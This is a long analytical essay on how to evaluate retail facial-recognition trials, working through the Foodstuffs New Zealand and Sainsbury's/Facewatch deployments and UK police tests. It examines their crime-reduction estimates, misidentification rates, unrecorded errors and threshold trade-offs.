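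The comparison weakened as the trial went on. According to Sagen, who cites paragraphs 116 to 120 of the Privacy Commissioner's inquiry report, the stores without facial recognition lost enthusiasm for taking part and supplied less good data. She says the trial began as a comparison between the two groups and became a "non-random controlled trial" of how outcomes changed over time. Sagen thinks this change is partly what made the trial fail. The loss of data is a more serious problem than the change of method. Comparing changes is usually better than comparing levels, so the new method is less worrying than she suggests.

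Poor reporting by comparison stores can make the system look less effective than it is. Suppose the comparison stores in the invented example had 500 incidents in the second period but logged only 450. The true effect would be 20%, but the evaluator would find 11%. But if Scarlatti responded by relying more on the trial stores' own earlier figures, the estimate would depend more on the background trend and could be wrong in either direction.

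Staff in stores with the system may also change what they report. They may log every raised voice because head office is watching, which would hide a real improvement. Or they may turn a known offender away at the door without logging the argument, which would exaggerate any improvement. Under-reporting is already common. Chris Brook-Carter, who runs a British charity for shop workers, told Retail Times that some workers never report abuse to their employer or the police. An evaluator can guard against changes in reporting by comparing the logs with something staff don't control, such as a sample of security footage or injury claims.

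MinterEllison's *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025) reports that Foodstuffs also raised the match threshold partway through the trial, after false alerts harmed two people. The trial's result is therefore an average over two settings, and the stores now use a third setting.

Even with perfect reporting, Foodstuffs could not have used the trial to answer the Commissioner's question about less intrusive options, because the comparison stores kept their usual security. To find out whether guards would work as well, it would have needed a third group of stores that spent the same amount on guards instead.

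### The 16% estimate

Scarlatti estimated that facial recognition reduced serious harm in the trial stores by 16%, or about 100 events, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024). Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, called 16% the firm's "best estimate". He attributed around half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to offenders staying away. The announcement reports "strong quantitative evidence" but gives no range of uncertainty.

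The size of the effect is believable. Staff approached someone roughly 870 times, after about half of the 1,742 alerts. If those approaches prevented 50 serious events, about one approach in 17 prevented one. That rate seems reasonable for people whom staff had listed because of earlier trouble. If repeat offenders caused 58% of serious harm in these stores, a 16% overall fall would require the harm they caused to drop by a little over a quarter. Scarlatti also found no detectable change in sales relative to other Foodstuffs stores, so a loss of customers probably doesn't explain the fall.

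The precision of the estimate is unclear. If 100 fewer events amounted to a 16% reduction, the trial stores would otherwise have had about 625. If each of the other three counts in a difference-in-differences calculation had also been about 625, the formula used above would give a 95% range from 1% to 28%. This is only a rough guide to what Scarlatti might have found. A longer baseline would narrow the range, while clustering and missing reports would widen it. There was probably some reduction, perhaps a sizeable one, but the estimate is probably too imprecise to distinguish 16% from, say, 10%.

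Barker argued that the benefits justified the risks and cited a survey in which 79% of people accepted facial recognition in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%. No trial of this size could detect a reduction that small. Distinguishing a 1% reduction from none would require around 160,000 incidents in each of the four counts.

The number of events that the company says it avoided has changed several times.

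| Announced | Period | Events avoided | Reduction | Implied total without the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Trial | 130 | Not given | Unknown |
| December 2024 | Trial | About 100 | 16% | About 625 |
| August 2026 | Trial | About 115 | 16% | About 720 |
| August 2026 | February 2024 to July 2026 | About 369 | 13% | About 2,840 |

The first figure was preliminary. The company's lawyer, Julian Benefield, said in RNZ's *Facial recognition tech credited for drop in supermarket assaults* (2024) that the evaluator was "very confident" of it. He said it was based on comparing trial stores with other stores and on evidence of offenders whom staff turned away or who stopped coming. But he could not say how much crime had fallen in the 25 trial stores, because the company did not yet have the breakdown. The final estimate was about a quarter lower than the first. "About 100" and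 "about 115" may be the same result rounded differently, since the company gives 16% with both. These changes are not alarming, but they show why a retailer should wait for the final analysis before announcing how many attacks it has prevented.

### Could 25 stores have expected 625 serious events?

O'Shea objected to the figures in the first announcement. From October 2023 to March 2024, Foodstuffs North Island had reported 130 incidents of assault or abuse across its 320 stores. It then said facial recognition had prevented 130 such incidents in just 25 stores over a similar period. Consumer NZ asked for the company's crime statistics and how many incidents it had expected in the trial stores. Foodstuffs refused to provide the statistics and didn't answer the second question.

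The final estimate widens the gap. It implies that the 25 trial stores would have had 625 serious events without the system, nearly five times as many as all 320 stores had reported. The trial lasted a month longer than O'Shea's period, but this makes little difference.

The most likely explanation is that the two figures count different things. O'Shea's figure covers assault and abuse, while Scarlatti's "serious harm" also includes "other aggressive or disorderly conduct". Disorderly conduct could include a lot of behaviour in which nobody is hit or personally abused, and staff might record it much more often than assault or abuse.

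Later figures allow a rough check of the 625 figure for the trial stores. All the company's stores together recorded 7,257 "harmful events" in 2025, a category that includes breaches of trespass notices, burglary and robbery as well as assault, threats and aggression. They recorded 554 trespass breaches in one quarter of 2024, or about 2,200 a year at that rate. Subtracting those leaves about 5,000 events a year, of which 25 average stores would have about 230 in seven months. The trial stores would need around three times the average rate to reach 625. That is quite possible, because the average includes the company's small-format Four Square stores, which were not in the trial, and the company had good reason to pick stores with a lot of trouble.

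The definitions can probably explain the gap, but they also change what the result means. Even if every assault or abuse incident in O'Shea's figures had happened in the trial stores, those incidents would account for only about 150 of the 625 expected events, after adjusting for the extra month. At least three quarters of the expected events must have been something else, unless the trial stores recorded assaults and abuse far more thoroughly than stores had done before. Foodstuffs' chief executive, Chris Quin, described the original 130 as incidents of people "being attacked or abused", but most of the prevented events may have been milder. Foodstuffs could settle the matter by publishing the actual and expected numbers in each category.

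### The fall in violent incidents

The Commissioner's inquiry highlighted a fall in the share of incidents that included physical violence. In the first half of the trial, 12 of 85 incidents (14%) did, compared with 1 of 48 (2%) in the second half, according to interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets*. The inquiry based its finding that the system worked partly on this evidence.

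Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the 13 violent incidents had been distributed at random among all 133 incidents, the 48 in the later half would have included no more than one violent incident about 2% of the time. The probability is about 3% if equally surprising results in the opposite direction also count (Fisher's exact test). The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, so it overstates the evidence if one person was behind several of the violent ones. It also assumes that nobody chose this comparison after looking at many others.

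A bigger difficulty is that the quoted passage does not define "incident". It can't mean every serious event in the trial stores, since Scarlatti's estimate implies more than 500 of those. It may mean only incidents that followed an alert. If so, the numbers could have fallen because the higher threshold produced fewer alerts, or because staff learned to watch people from a distance instead of confronting them. Calmer handling of alerts would be an improvement, but it would not show that violence in the store as a whole had fallen.

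The system was also running in both halves of the trial, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened without it. Total incidents fell by 44% between the two halves, close to the 42% quarterly fall in serious incidents across the company. Although the periods only partly overlap, something besides facial recognition may have been reducing incidents in all the company's stores. But recorded assaults across all stores rose from 29 in July to September 2023 to 40 in the same months of 2024, which makes the single violent incident in the second half of the trial look more like an effect of the system. Figures for total and violent incidents in the comparison stores would show which reading is right.

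### Where offenders go and whether they come back

Half of Scarlatti's estimated effect came from offenders staying away, but they may have gone elsewhere. Each Foodstuffs store has its own watchlist, so an offender who avoids one supermarket because of its cameras can enter another without being recognised.

Displacement, where offenders move to other stores instead of stopping, can make a useless system look good. Suppose facial recognition prevents nothing, but 30 incidents move from trial stores to comparison stores. The trial stores have 30 fewer incidents and the comparison stores 30 more, so an evaluator who subtracts one change from the other will find a benefit of 60 incidents. If the offenders go to a rival chain instead, the evaluator will correctly measure the benefit to Foodstuffs but miss the added incidents that the rival's staff face.

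Publicity can have the opposite effect. Quin suggested that the "well-publicised" trial might have contributed to the company-wide fall in crime. If offenders avoided every Foodstuffs store because they didn't know which ones had the cameras, the comparison stores benefited too, and the trial understated the technology's effect. Evaluators can look for both effects by checking whether incidents changed more in comparison stores close to a trial store than in distant ones. They would need police or industry data to check for changes at rival shops.

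Deterrence may also fade if offenders learn that an alert often has no consequences. In the Foodstuffs trial, staff observed the person but did nothing else in about a quarter of cases, and took no action in another quarter. Sagen says published studies show that security cameras deter less over time, though she does not name any.

The figures to July 2026 are only weak evidence that the effect has faded somewhat. If 115 of the 369 avoided events belong to the seven-month trial, the system avoided about 16 a month during the trial and 12 a month afterwards. The implied reduction in serious harm fell from 16% to about 12%, but the 16% is uncertain enough that the difference could easily be noise.

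Foodstuffs also reports that over the whole period facial recognition reduced shoplifting by 23% and breaches of trespass notices by 31%. Staff with the system are better at spotting banned people, which should increase recorded breaches, so the fall suggests that banned people were coming back less often.

### Sainsbury's and the offenders who "did not return"

The British supermarket chain Sainsbury's began using Facewatch in two stores, in Sydenham and Bath, in September 2025. By January it reported a 46% reduction in "theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour" and said that 92% of offenders did not return (Sainsbury's, *We must put safety first in our stores*, 2026). The reported reduction is almost three times the one Scarlatti estimated in New Zealand, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

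Sainsbury's does not mention any comparison stores. It also doesn't give the number of incidents, which could have fallen from 50 to 27 or from 500 to 270. If the company chose the two stores because they had recently had a lot of trouble, regression to the mean could account for part of the fall. With only two stores, the arrest of one prolific thief could also account for part of it.

The national trend may have helped as well. Violence and abuse against British shop workers fell 20%, from 2,000 incidents a day to 1,600, in the year that ended just before the Sainsbury's trial, according to the British Retail Consortium's *BRC Crime Report 2026* (2026). The trade body credits better policing, closer cooperation with the authorities and retailers' spending on security. If incidents at the two stores would have fallen a further 20% anyway, the system's effect would be about 32%, because 54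 incidents is 32% fewer than 80. That would still be a large effect, but without comparison stores, evaluators can only guess at the right adjustment.

Missed matches can also inflate the 92% figure. A shop learns that an offender has returned mainly from the software's alerts, so it counts any offender the software misses as someone who did not return. Suppose a shop lists 100 offenders and 20 of them come back once. If the software recognises only 8 of the 20, the shop will report that 92% stayed away, when the true figure is 80%. The reported figure rises as the software misses more returning offenders, including those who have learned to cover their faces. Only a separate measurement of missed matches can show how large the error is.

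Even a correct figure would need a comparison, because many offenders would not have returned anyway. Some steal once on impulse, some move away, and some are in prison. Anyone staff listed in the last week of the trial had only a few days to return. A fair comparison would require knowing how many similar offenders return to similar stores over the same number of weeks without the system. This is hard to find out because the stores would need some way to recognise them. A store could run the software for a while and record matches without alerting staff, but it would then be scanning every customer without protecting anyone.

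Sainsbury's expanded the system quickly because of these results. In January 2026 it added five London stores, partly to see how the system works when several stores in one area adopt it together. This could provide some evidence on whether crime moves elsewhere, if the company also tracks crime at nearby stores without the system. By mid-2026 the system was live in more than 55 stores, with another 150 due before Christmas, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury’s triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*.

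An expansion on this scale is a good opportunity for a proper trial. No company can equip 150 stores on the same day, so some have to wait. If Sainsbury's chose the order at random, it could compare the stores that already had the system with those still waiting. Every store would eventually get the cameras, and by Christmas the company would have far better evidence than two stores can provide. The drawback is that the most dangerous stores might not go first, which a manager worried about staff safety could reasonably refuse. As a compromise, Sainsbury's could equip the few most dangerous stores immediately and randomise the order of the rest.

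### The South Island trial

The other Foodstuffs cooperative, Foodstuffs South Island, ran a three-month trial in three Christchurch supermarkets from October 2025 to January 2026. It reported 531 confirmed matches and no misidentifications. It also says that threatening or harmful incidents "dropped" and that, according to staff, repeat offenders were less likely to return. It gives no figure for the drop and doesn't describe any comparison stores. It is keeping the system in all three supermarkets and adding it to a fourth.

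The 531 matches are hard to reconcile with strong deterrence. They average about two a day in each store, more than eight times the rate in the North Island trial, even though the South Island watchlist was supposed to include only people who had been violent, threatening or aggressive. A few people may have returned repeatedly, or the software may have been better at recognising people on the watchlist. A monthly count of the different people matched would show whether those on the watchlist were staying away.

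The trial could also affect only part of the problem. RNZ's *Facial recognition report shows teenagers are worst threat to South Island supermarkets* (2025) reports that six of the cooperative's top ten offenders were under 18, and that the cooperative does not put minors on the watchlist. The company replied that the trial was meant to test whether the technology helps with adult repeat offenders. That is a fair aim, but staff face threats from teenagers too, so the change in all incidents also matters. Incidents involving minors could serve as a rough comparison group, since the watchlist can't affect them directly. If they fell as much as incidents involving adults, something other than the watchlist probably caused the drop.

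The system's purpose has also widened since the trial began. Foodstuffs South Island's *FSSI Privacy Impact Assessment Report*, written for the trial, describes the aim as reducing "serious threatening behaviour" by repeat offenders. The cooperative's later assessment, written as it moves from testing the technology to using it, describes the aim as reducing "serious retail crime". If the new wording covers theft without threats, the cooperative also needs evidence about theft, because a drop in threatening incidents wouldn't show that theft had fallen.

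## Counting people wrongly identified

An error rate depends on which mistakes are counted and what total they are divided by. The New Zealand trial prevented an estimated 100 serious events, but staff approached the wrong person at least nine times, and in two of those cases they asked the person to leave. Foodstuffs North Island described this as getting it right "over 98% of the time". With equally correct arithmetic, a critic could say that staff never confirmed 31% of the alerts, and a vendor could say that the system led to one mistake in every 25 million scans.

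### One trial, several error rates

The trial's 225,972,004 scans produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them, left 534 unconfirmed and approached someone roughly 870 times.

The number of scans is easy to get wrong. interest.co.nz reported "nearly 226,000" faces instead of nearly 226 million, which would make the error rate per scan a thousand times higher. The smaller number is impossible, because over 25 stores and 213 days it would mean only 42 scans per store per day. The correct total gives about 42,000 per store per day, counting repeat scans of the same people.

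| Wrong approaches | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per scan | 9 ÷ 225,972,004 | 1 in 25 million | How often does one scan of a face end in a wrong approach? |
| Per alert | 9 ÷ 1,742 | 1 in 194 | How often does an alert end in a wrong approach? |
| Per confirmed match | 9 ÷ 1,208 | 1 in 134 | How many known mistakes are there for each match that staff accept? |
| Per approach, final count | 9 ÷ about 870 | About 1 in 97 | When staff approach someone after an alert, how often is it the wrong person? |
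| Per approach, Consumer NZ's earlier count | 5 ÷ about 875 | 1 in 175 | The same, using the cases known in October 2024 |

The rate of wrong identifications per scan is the least useful measure. If a retailer set its cameras to scan twice as often, the rate would halve, but staff would accuse just as many people.

The rate per alert is useful to a manager who wants to know how often the whole process, including the staff check, ends with staff approaching the wrong person. But it includes alerts after which staff approached nobody, and those could not have led to a wrong approach. The weakness of the rate per confirmed match is that staff may have changed their records after discovering a mistake, in which case some or all of the nine are not among the 1,208 confirmed matches.

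The rate per approach is the best of these for measuring harm to shoppers, because both of its numbers include only people whom staff approached. It is probably also the source of the company's "over 98%". Staff made nine mistakes in 870 approaches, so they were right just under 99% of the time. Dividing the nine mistakes by all 1,742 alerts would have allowed the company to claim 99.5%. But its lawyer, Julian Benefield, introduced the figure with the words "1,742 positive alerts", even though staff had not confirmed 534 of them.

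A shopper might prefer to know her risk per visit. If the cameras scanned each shopper ten times per visit, there were about 23 million visits and one wrong approach for every 2.5 million. The average risk is very small but not evenly spread. Someone who looks like a person on her local store's watchlist could trigger an alert every time she buys groceries.

The count of misidentifications can change too. When the trial ended, Foodstuffs North Island announced "one well reported case of misidentification" and four cases in which staff established a customer's identity after speaking to them. O'Shea pointed out that incorrect matches had also led staff to approach those four customers, which made five misidentifications. O'Shea also divided by approaches instead of alerts, and the two changes raised the rate from about 1 in 1,750 to 1 in 175. By December 2024, Scarlatti had found nine cases,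 or about 1 in 97 approaches. The reported error rate had risen 18-fold in three months entirely because of how people counted.

### What "confirmed" means

Some of the 534 unconfirmed alerts may have been correct. Staff will have rejected some because the faces were clearly different. In other cases, the shopper may have left before anyone looked, or staff may not have recorded the result. If every confirmed match was correct, between 0% and 31% of alerts were false. The share could exceed 31% if some confirmed matches were wrong.

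British police use stricter terms. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) reserves "confirmed true alert" for cases where an officer has engaged with the person and determined that they are the one in the watchlist picture. An operator who has only compared the images can call it a "true alert".

In the New Zealand trial, staff confirmed 1,208 matches but approached only about 870 people, so they must have confirmed at least 340 or so matches without speaking to the person, presumably by comparing pictures. If any of these matches were wrong, staff may have followed the wrong person around the store or watched her on camera. Those errors would also be misidentifications, but Scarlatti's nine cases include only people whom staff approached.

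Speaking to the shopper does not always show whether the match was correct either, because an offender may deny everything and an innocent person may leave quietly to avoid a scene. In the Rotorua case, staff banned a woman even though she had shown them identification. If she had told nobody, the store might well have recorded her as a confirmed match.

### Police figures per face and per alert

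Police forces usually divide false alerts by the number of people who pass the camera. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) advises keeping this false alert rate at 0.1% or less in most deployments. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that the measure makes facial recognition look much more accurate than it is. Its example is a deployment at Oxford Circus in London in February 2020, when the system scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. The false alert rate was 0.08%, which meets the College's guideline, but seven of the eight alerts were wrong.

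Both figures are valid. The 0.08% figure is roughly a passer-by's chance of triggering a false alert, while an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know that most alerts that day were wrong.

Two other British deployments had almost the same rate of false alerts, but very different proportions of their alerts were correct. Biometric Update reports that Essex Police had one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts. The British Transport Police had one in more than 330,000 faces at London stations, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Essex had 61 alerts, of which 60, or 98.4%, were correct (Biometric Update). The false alert at the stations was the only alert there, so the transport police's figure was 0%, though a single alert could only have given 0% or 100%. The most likely reason for the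 difference is that more people on the watchlists walked past the cameras in Essex, although the cameras at the stations could also have missed some.

The supplier of the Essex system preferred to use match attempts as the denominator, which gave an accuracy of 99.9997%. Big Brother Watch and others criticised the force's assessment for inconsistencies and poor methodology. Even if every number in the assessment is correct, the 99.9997% figure mostly reflects people who were not on the watchlist and triggered no alert.

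Shops shouldn't adopt the police guideline of 0.1%. A supermarket with 3,000 visits a day could have three false alerts every day and still meet it. The New Zealand stores averaged about one alert of any kind every three days.

### Errors that nobody recorded

All these calculations include only mistakes that someone noticed and recorded. The Privacy Commissioner's inquiry warned that the true number of misidentifications could be higher than nine because of limits in the data. According to Sagen, who quotes the inquiry report, its review of store notes found up to 13 cases in which staff either approached someone without two people verifying the match or learned afterwards that they had the wrong person.

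Another 104 cases had unclear notes. In 70 of them, the notes did not show whether the person was a match or whether staff approached them. In 31, staff clearly had approached someone but did not record whether it was a match, and three more had similar gaps. Sagen adds the 104 to the 13 and arrives at 117 potential failures among 1,736 alerts, or about 1 in 15. (Her total differs slightly from the official 1,742, but this hardly affects the rate.)

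The 117 is an upper bound on the number of failures. It would be the true number only if staff had made a mistake in every case with unclear notes, and a missing note is not evidence of a mistake. Even the 13 are not necessarily all misidentifications, since a guard who skips the second check may still approach the right person. Sagen at first calls the 117 "potential" failures but later treats them as actual ones.

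The figure of 117 is also an upper bound only on failures in cases that the notes leave unresolved. It excludes any case in which two employees agreed on a match and recorded it properly but were both wrong.

An evaluator can narrow the range by making assumptions about the 104 unclear cases and stating them. If staff were wrong in these cases as often as in the known approaches, about 1% of the time, there would be one more misidentification, making ten. If they were wrong in 31% of them, the share of alerts that staff did not confirm, there would be about 32 more, making 41. The true number is more likely to be between ten and 41 than to be 117, but it is hard to say where in that range it falls, because the notes are probably not missing at random. Employees may write less after a heated or embarrassing encounter, or when nothing happened.

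### What a confidence interval leaves out

Nine is a small number, and chance alone could have made it several higher or lower. If misidentifications happen independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 17. A process averaging 4 cases per trial would produce nine or more only about 2.5% of the time, and one averaging 17 would produce nine or fewer about as rarely. The interval corresponds to a rate of roughly 1 in 210 to 1 in 50 approaches.

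This interval describes how much the count might vary if the company repeated the trial with the same quality of records. It does not include mistakes that nobody recorded. If staff record only half of their mistakes, the best estimate is 18 and the range is about 8 to 34. A longer trial with the same poor records would give a more precise estimate, but it would still leave out the unrecorded mistakes.

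Foodstuffs South Island reported no misidentifications among the 531 confirmed matches in its own trial. A common rule of thumb is that if nothing goes wrong in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in *n*, which here is 1 in 177. The result is still somewhat surprising, because if the two companies had the same rate of recorded mistakes per confirmed match, there would be only about a 4% chance that all nine recorded mistakes would come from the North Island. The South Island staff may have been more careful, or they may have recorded fewer of their mistakes.

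Evaluators can estimate the number of missing cases by comparing two separate lists of errors. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. Suppose staff notes contain nine misidentifications, customer complaints reveal six, and three appear on both lists. The notes include half of the cases that customers complained about, so they probably include about half of all cases, which would make the total 18. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. In practice, a loud argument at the door will probably be on both lists and a quiet mistake on neither, so the estimate will usually be too low.

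Complaints alone are a poor guide to how many people are wrongly identified. A shopper whom staff follow but never speak to may not know she has anything to complain about. Someone whom staff do approach may not learn that facial recognition was involved, may accept an apology and leave, or may want to forget the incident. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) also notes that a rise in privacy complaints could mean either more harm or more people who know their rights.

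### Does the system cause more wrong approaches?

Staff in shops without facial recognition also mistake customers for known offenders. An evaluator should therefore ask how many people the staff would have wrongly approached without the system.

In the passage of the inquiry report that Sagen quotes, Scarlatti's best judgement as evaluator is that the greater number of approaches makes it "most likely that FRT increases the likelihood that people are falsely approached". This is plausible even if staff become more accurate. Suppose that staff relying on memory approach 200 people and are wrong about 3% of them, or six people. With facial recognition, they approach 870 and are wrong about 1%, or roughly nine people. The error rate falls by two thirds, but guards wrongly question about 50% more people.

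Comparison stores could test this judgement, but only if their staff record wrong approaches as carefully as staff in the trial stores. That is unlikely to happen unprompted, because an employee who stops someone they think they remember has no alert to attach a note to.

Scarlatti attributed around half of the reduction in harm to the extra approaches, so they are also part of how the system works. On the recorded figures, the trial prevented about 11 serious events for every person wrongly approached. If there were actually 41 wrong approaches, it prevented between two and three for each one. Many people would accept the first ratio but hesitate at the second, so the missing notes matter for judging the system's proportionality as well as its accuracy.

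### What 99.98% accuracy could mean

Sainsbury's has quoted Facewatch's 99.98% accuracy figure for the system in its own stores, according to Grocery Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting*. The closest thing to a public definition of the figure is in Salivio's (2026) *Facewatch launches crime platform with police alerts*. Two algorithms check each match before a person verifies it, and Facewatch says this produces 99.98% "operational accuracy" before an alert goes to the retailer.

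This explains when Facewatch measures accuracy, but not which total it divides by. The number of errors the accuracy figure allows depends greatly on that total. Facewatch sent 297,433 alerts in the first half of 2026, or 1,643 a day (Mitchell, 2026, *UK retailers get 297,433 alerts on repeat offenders*). It does not say how many shoppers its cameras scan, so the table assumes a million a day, or 2,000 stores with 500 visits each.

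| If 99.98% is the share of... | Errors allowed in six months |
|---|---|
| Alerts that are about the right person | About 60 false alerts |
| Shoppers whom the system handles correctly | Up to about 36,000 false alerts, or one alert in eight |
| Correct comparisons between a shopper and one face on a ten-face watchlist | About 360,000 false alerts |
| Visits by listed people that trigger an alert | One missed match in 5,000 such visits, and any number of false alerts |
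| Alerts that nobody has reported as wrong | About 60 reported errors, and any number of unreported ones |

The figure can't be the accuracy of single comparisons after all the checks, because that would mean more false alerts than there were alerts in total. It is also unlikely to be the share of listed people recognised. Measuring that requires a seeded test, and missing only one visit in 5,000 would be extraordinary in a shop.

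The phrase "before an alert is sent" best fits reading Facewatch's 99.98% as the share of alerts that are correct. That would be far better than the 69% of alerts that staff confirmed in New Zealand, but the two figures are not quite comparable because Facewatch counts alerts after a human check and Foodstuffs counted them before one.

It would still matter who decides that an alert was correct. If Facewatch's analysts both approve alerts and judge them afterwards, a stranger who looks enough like an offender to fool them is counted as a correct match. It is also unclear how many alerts the analysts see. Asian Trader writes that they check a match when it "requires human intervention", which suggests that some alerts go out without a human check. Alerts reach the shop in nine seconds on average, including those the analysts examine.

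Facewatch has also given a figure of 99.87% for "live conditions", again without defining it. If both percentages measure the share of correct alerts, the lower one would mean about 390 false alerts in six months instead of 60. Because both figures are so close to 100%, the difference is easier to see by comparing the errors.

Facewatch calculates its 99.98% figure before sending an alert, so the figure leaves out what happens next in the shop, however it is defined. Staff wrongly told Warren Rajah to leave a Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle although he was not in Facewatch's database, and the company blamed human error. His case would not reduce the 99.98%, and neither would wrongly adding someone to the database.

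Individual mistakes in the news do not disprove the 99.98% figure either, because even if that share of alerts is right, the system will still wrongly flag some people every month. OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026) reports that Sainsbury's suspended the system at one London store in August 2026 after a wrong identification led to a customer, Matt Arnold, being publicly ejected.

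The number of people who have come forward is a better challenge to the 99.98% figure. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) reports that the group was in contact with 21 innocent people over the past year who had been wrongly flagged by shops using the technology. Facewatch sent more than 500,000 alerts in 2025, so on the favourable reading about 100 of them were false. It would be surprising if a fifth of those shoppers had been in contact with one campaign group, especially as some would never have known about the alert. Either there are more false alerts than Facewatch's figure implies, or many of the 21 suffered from wrongful watchlist entries and staff mistakes that the figure does not cover. Some may also have been in shops that use another supplier. In any case, the figure does not measure an innocent shopper's chance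 of being left alone.

### The counts a trial should publish

Essex Police publish a short list of numbers for each deployment. One recent entry shows 12,566 faces seen, a watchlist of 2,305, 11 alerts, no incorrect alerts, nine correct interventions and no incorrect ones. Anyone can use such a list to calculate several error rates and decide which one matters. Shops could publish the same for each store every month, with some additions:

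- **Visits and scans.** A simple counter at the door can supply the number of visits. The shop should also give the length of the watchlist and the match threshold, with the date of any change.
- **Alerts by result.** Staff rejected the alert, confirmed it from pictures alone, confirmed it after speaking to the person, or never resolved it. These four numbers should add up to the total.
- **What staff did.** They approached the person, watched them, called the police or did nothing.
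- **Known misidentifications.** These should include people whom staff followed or watched without speaking to them. For each case the shop should record the cause, what happened to the person and how the mistake came to light.
- **Wrongful entries.** The shop should count these separately, because they do not appear as false alerts.
- **Wrong approaches without an alert.** Both the trial stores and the comparison stores should record these, so that an evaluator can tell whether the system has increased the total.

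Cases with incomplete notes should be reported separately. If Foodstuffs had published its 104 unclear cases alongside the nine known mistakes, readers could have calculated the range of possible mistakes themselves, without relying on either "over 98%" or 117 failures to summarise the whole trial.

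## Testing for missed matches and for unequal error rates

A store's alert records omit missed matches, so they can't be used to work out how often a system fails to recognise people on the watchlist, or whether it is more likely to identify people of some ethnicities than others. In Essex Police's records, 60 of 61 alerts were correct. But when University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to test the system during one of the force's deployments, it recognised only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that it was also significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities.

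A shop's log has the same gaps, and if it leaves out skin tone and ethnicity, nobody can later work out which groups the mistakes affected.

Staff can find some missed matches after an incident by checking whether the culprit was already on the watchlist and whether the system raised an alert. At Foodstuffs North Island, the security cameras send separate feeds to the recording system and the facial recognition software, so footage can remain available after the software's own images are gone. The check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it covers only listed people who cause trouble again and whom somebody recognises on the footage. To measure how often the system misses people, testers have to know who is entering the store.

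### How a seeded test works

In a shop, a seeded test could go like this:

1. The testers recruit volunteers from every group they want to compare, and ask each for their ethnicity, sex, age and height.
2. They put the volunteers' pictures on a watchlist. The pictures should be as poor as the shop's usual ones, such as a frame of security footage taken from above.
3. The volunteers walk in past the live cameras several times each, and scan a badge after every walk so that the testers know who passed and when.
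4. The testers compare the badge scans with the alerts and count the missed matches and false alerts.
5. They repeat the comparison at several thresholds, most easily by replaying saved video, and calculate both error rates for each group.

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, ran a large test of this kind for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in the summer of 2022. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76 joined the crowds walking past police cameras on four days in London and one in Cardiff. Most of the volunteers came from agencies that supply film extras, and those under 18 were police cadets.

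NPL kept the volunteers off the real watchlist to avoid interrupting the police operation. It saved the video of about 4,000 walks and later ran it through the same software with test watchlists. It could use each walk twice, checking for a missed match with the volunteers' own pictures on the list and for a false alert with only other people's pictures on it.

The list of other people contained about 178,000 police custody pictures. NPL needed a list this long to get enough false alerts to compare groups. At the software's default threshold, it got about a dozen false alerts. With a list of 10,000 faces, closer to what the Metropolitan Police used, the same walks would have produced less than one on average.

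### What the police test found

The software came from the Japanese company NEC, and its default threshold was 0.60. The three columns on the right give the number of volunteers who triggered at least one false alert.

| Threshold | Missed matches | False alerts per walk | Black volunteers (111) | Asian volunteers (98) | White volunteers (170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 6% | 1 in 87 | 22 | 8 | 3 |
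| 0.58 | 12% | 1 in 208 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 15% | 1 in 400 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 18% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 21% | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Settings other than the threshold also affect error rates. When NPL let the software accept slightly poorer views of a face, missed matches at a threshold of 0.60 fell from 15% to 11%, and false alerts rose by about a fifth. An evaluator who records only the threshold could therefore compare two differently configured systems without knowing it.

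The system also missed more of the listed volunteers when the street was crowded (15%) than at quieter times (9%). On the busiest day it missed 23% of those shorter than 170 cm, compared with 9% of those who were taller, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. The same problem may occur at a supermarket entrance on a Friday evening.

In Cardiff the temperature reached 33°C and the cameras malfunctioned. The police installed a replacement without the usual adjustments, and it recognised significantly fewer volunteers until NPL replayed the video with different software settings. In a shop, a badly adjusted replacement camera would produce fewer alerts, which a manager could easily mistake for offenders staying away.

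A shop would probably do worse than these figures. NPL took sharp portraits of the volunteers within a day or two of the walks, while a Foodstuffs entry can be two years old and come from security footage. The testers also asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and left out anyone wearing a mask. But the results are for 2022 software. An earlier version from the same company had missed 28%, so newer products may have improved again.

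### The price of a higher threshold

Both the trial's evaluator and the Privacy Commissioner's office recommended a threshold above the original 90%. Foodstuffs North Island raised it to 92.5% and then 93%, but has given no figures for how many false alerts this avoided or how many more matches the system missed.

It may be able to work out part of the answer from old alerts. The later setting would have suppressed every alert from the early months that scored between 90% and 92.5%. Suppose there were 300 of these, and staff confirmed 100 and left 200 unconfirmed. The trial's own results give a rough idea of what suppressing them would mean:

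- **Wrong approaches avoided.** There were nine known wrong approaches and 534 unconfirmed alerts, or one for every 59. Suppressing 200 would avoid three or four wrong approaches.
- **Serious events allowed.** The evaluator's estimate implies that approaching offenders prevented about 50 serious events. With 1,208 confirmed matches, that is one for every 24. Losing 100 would allow about four more events.

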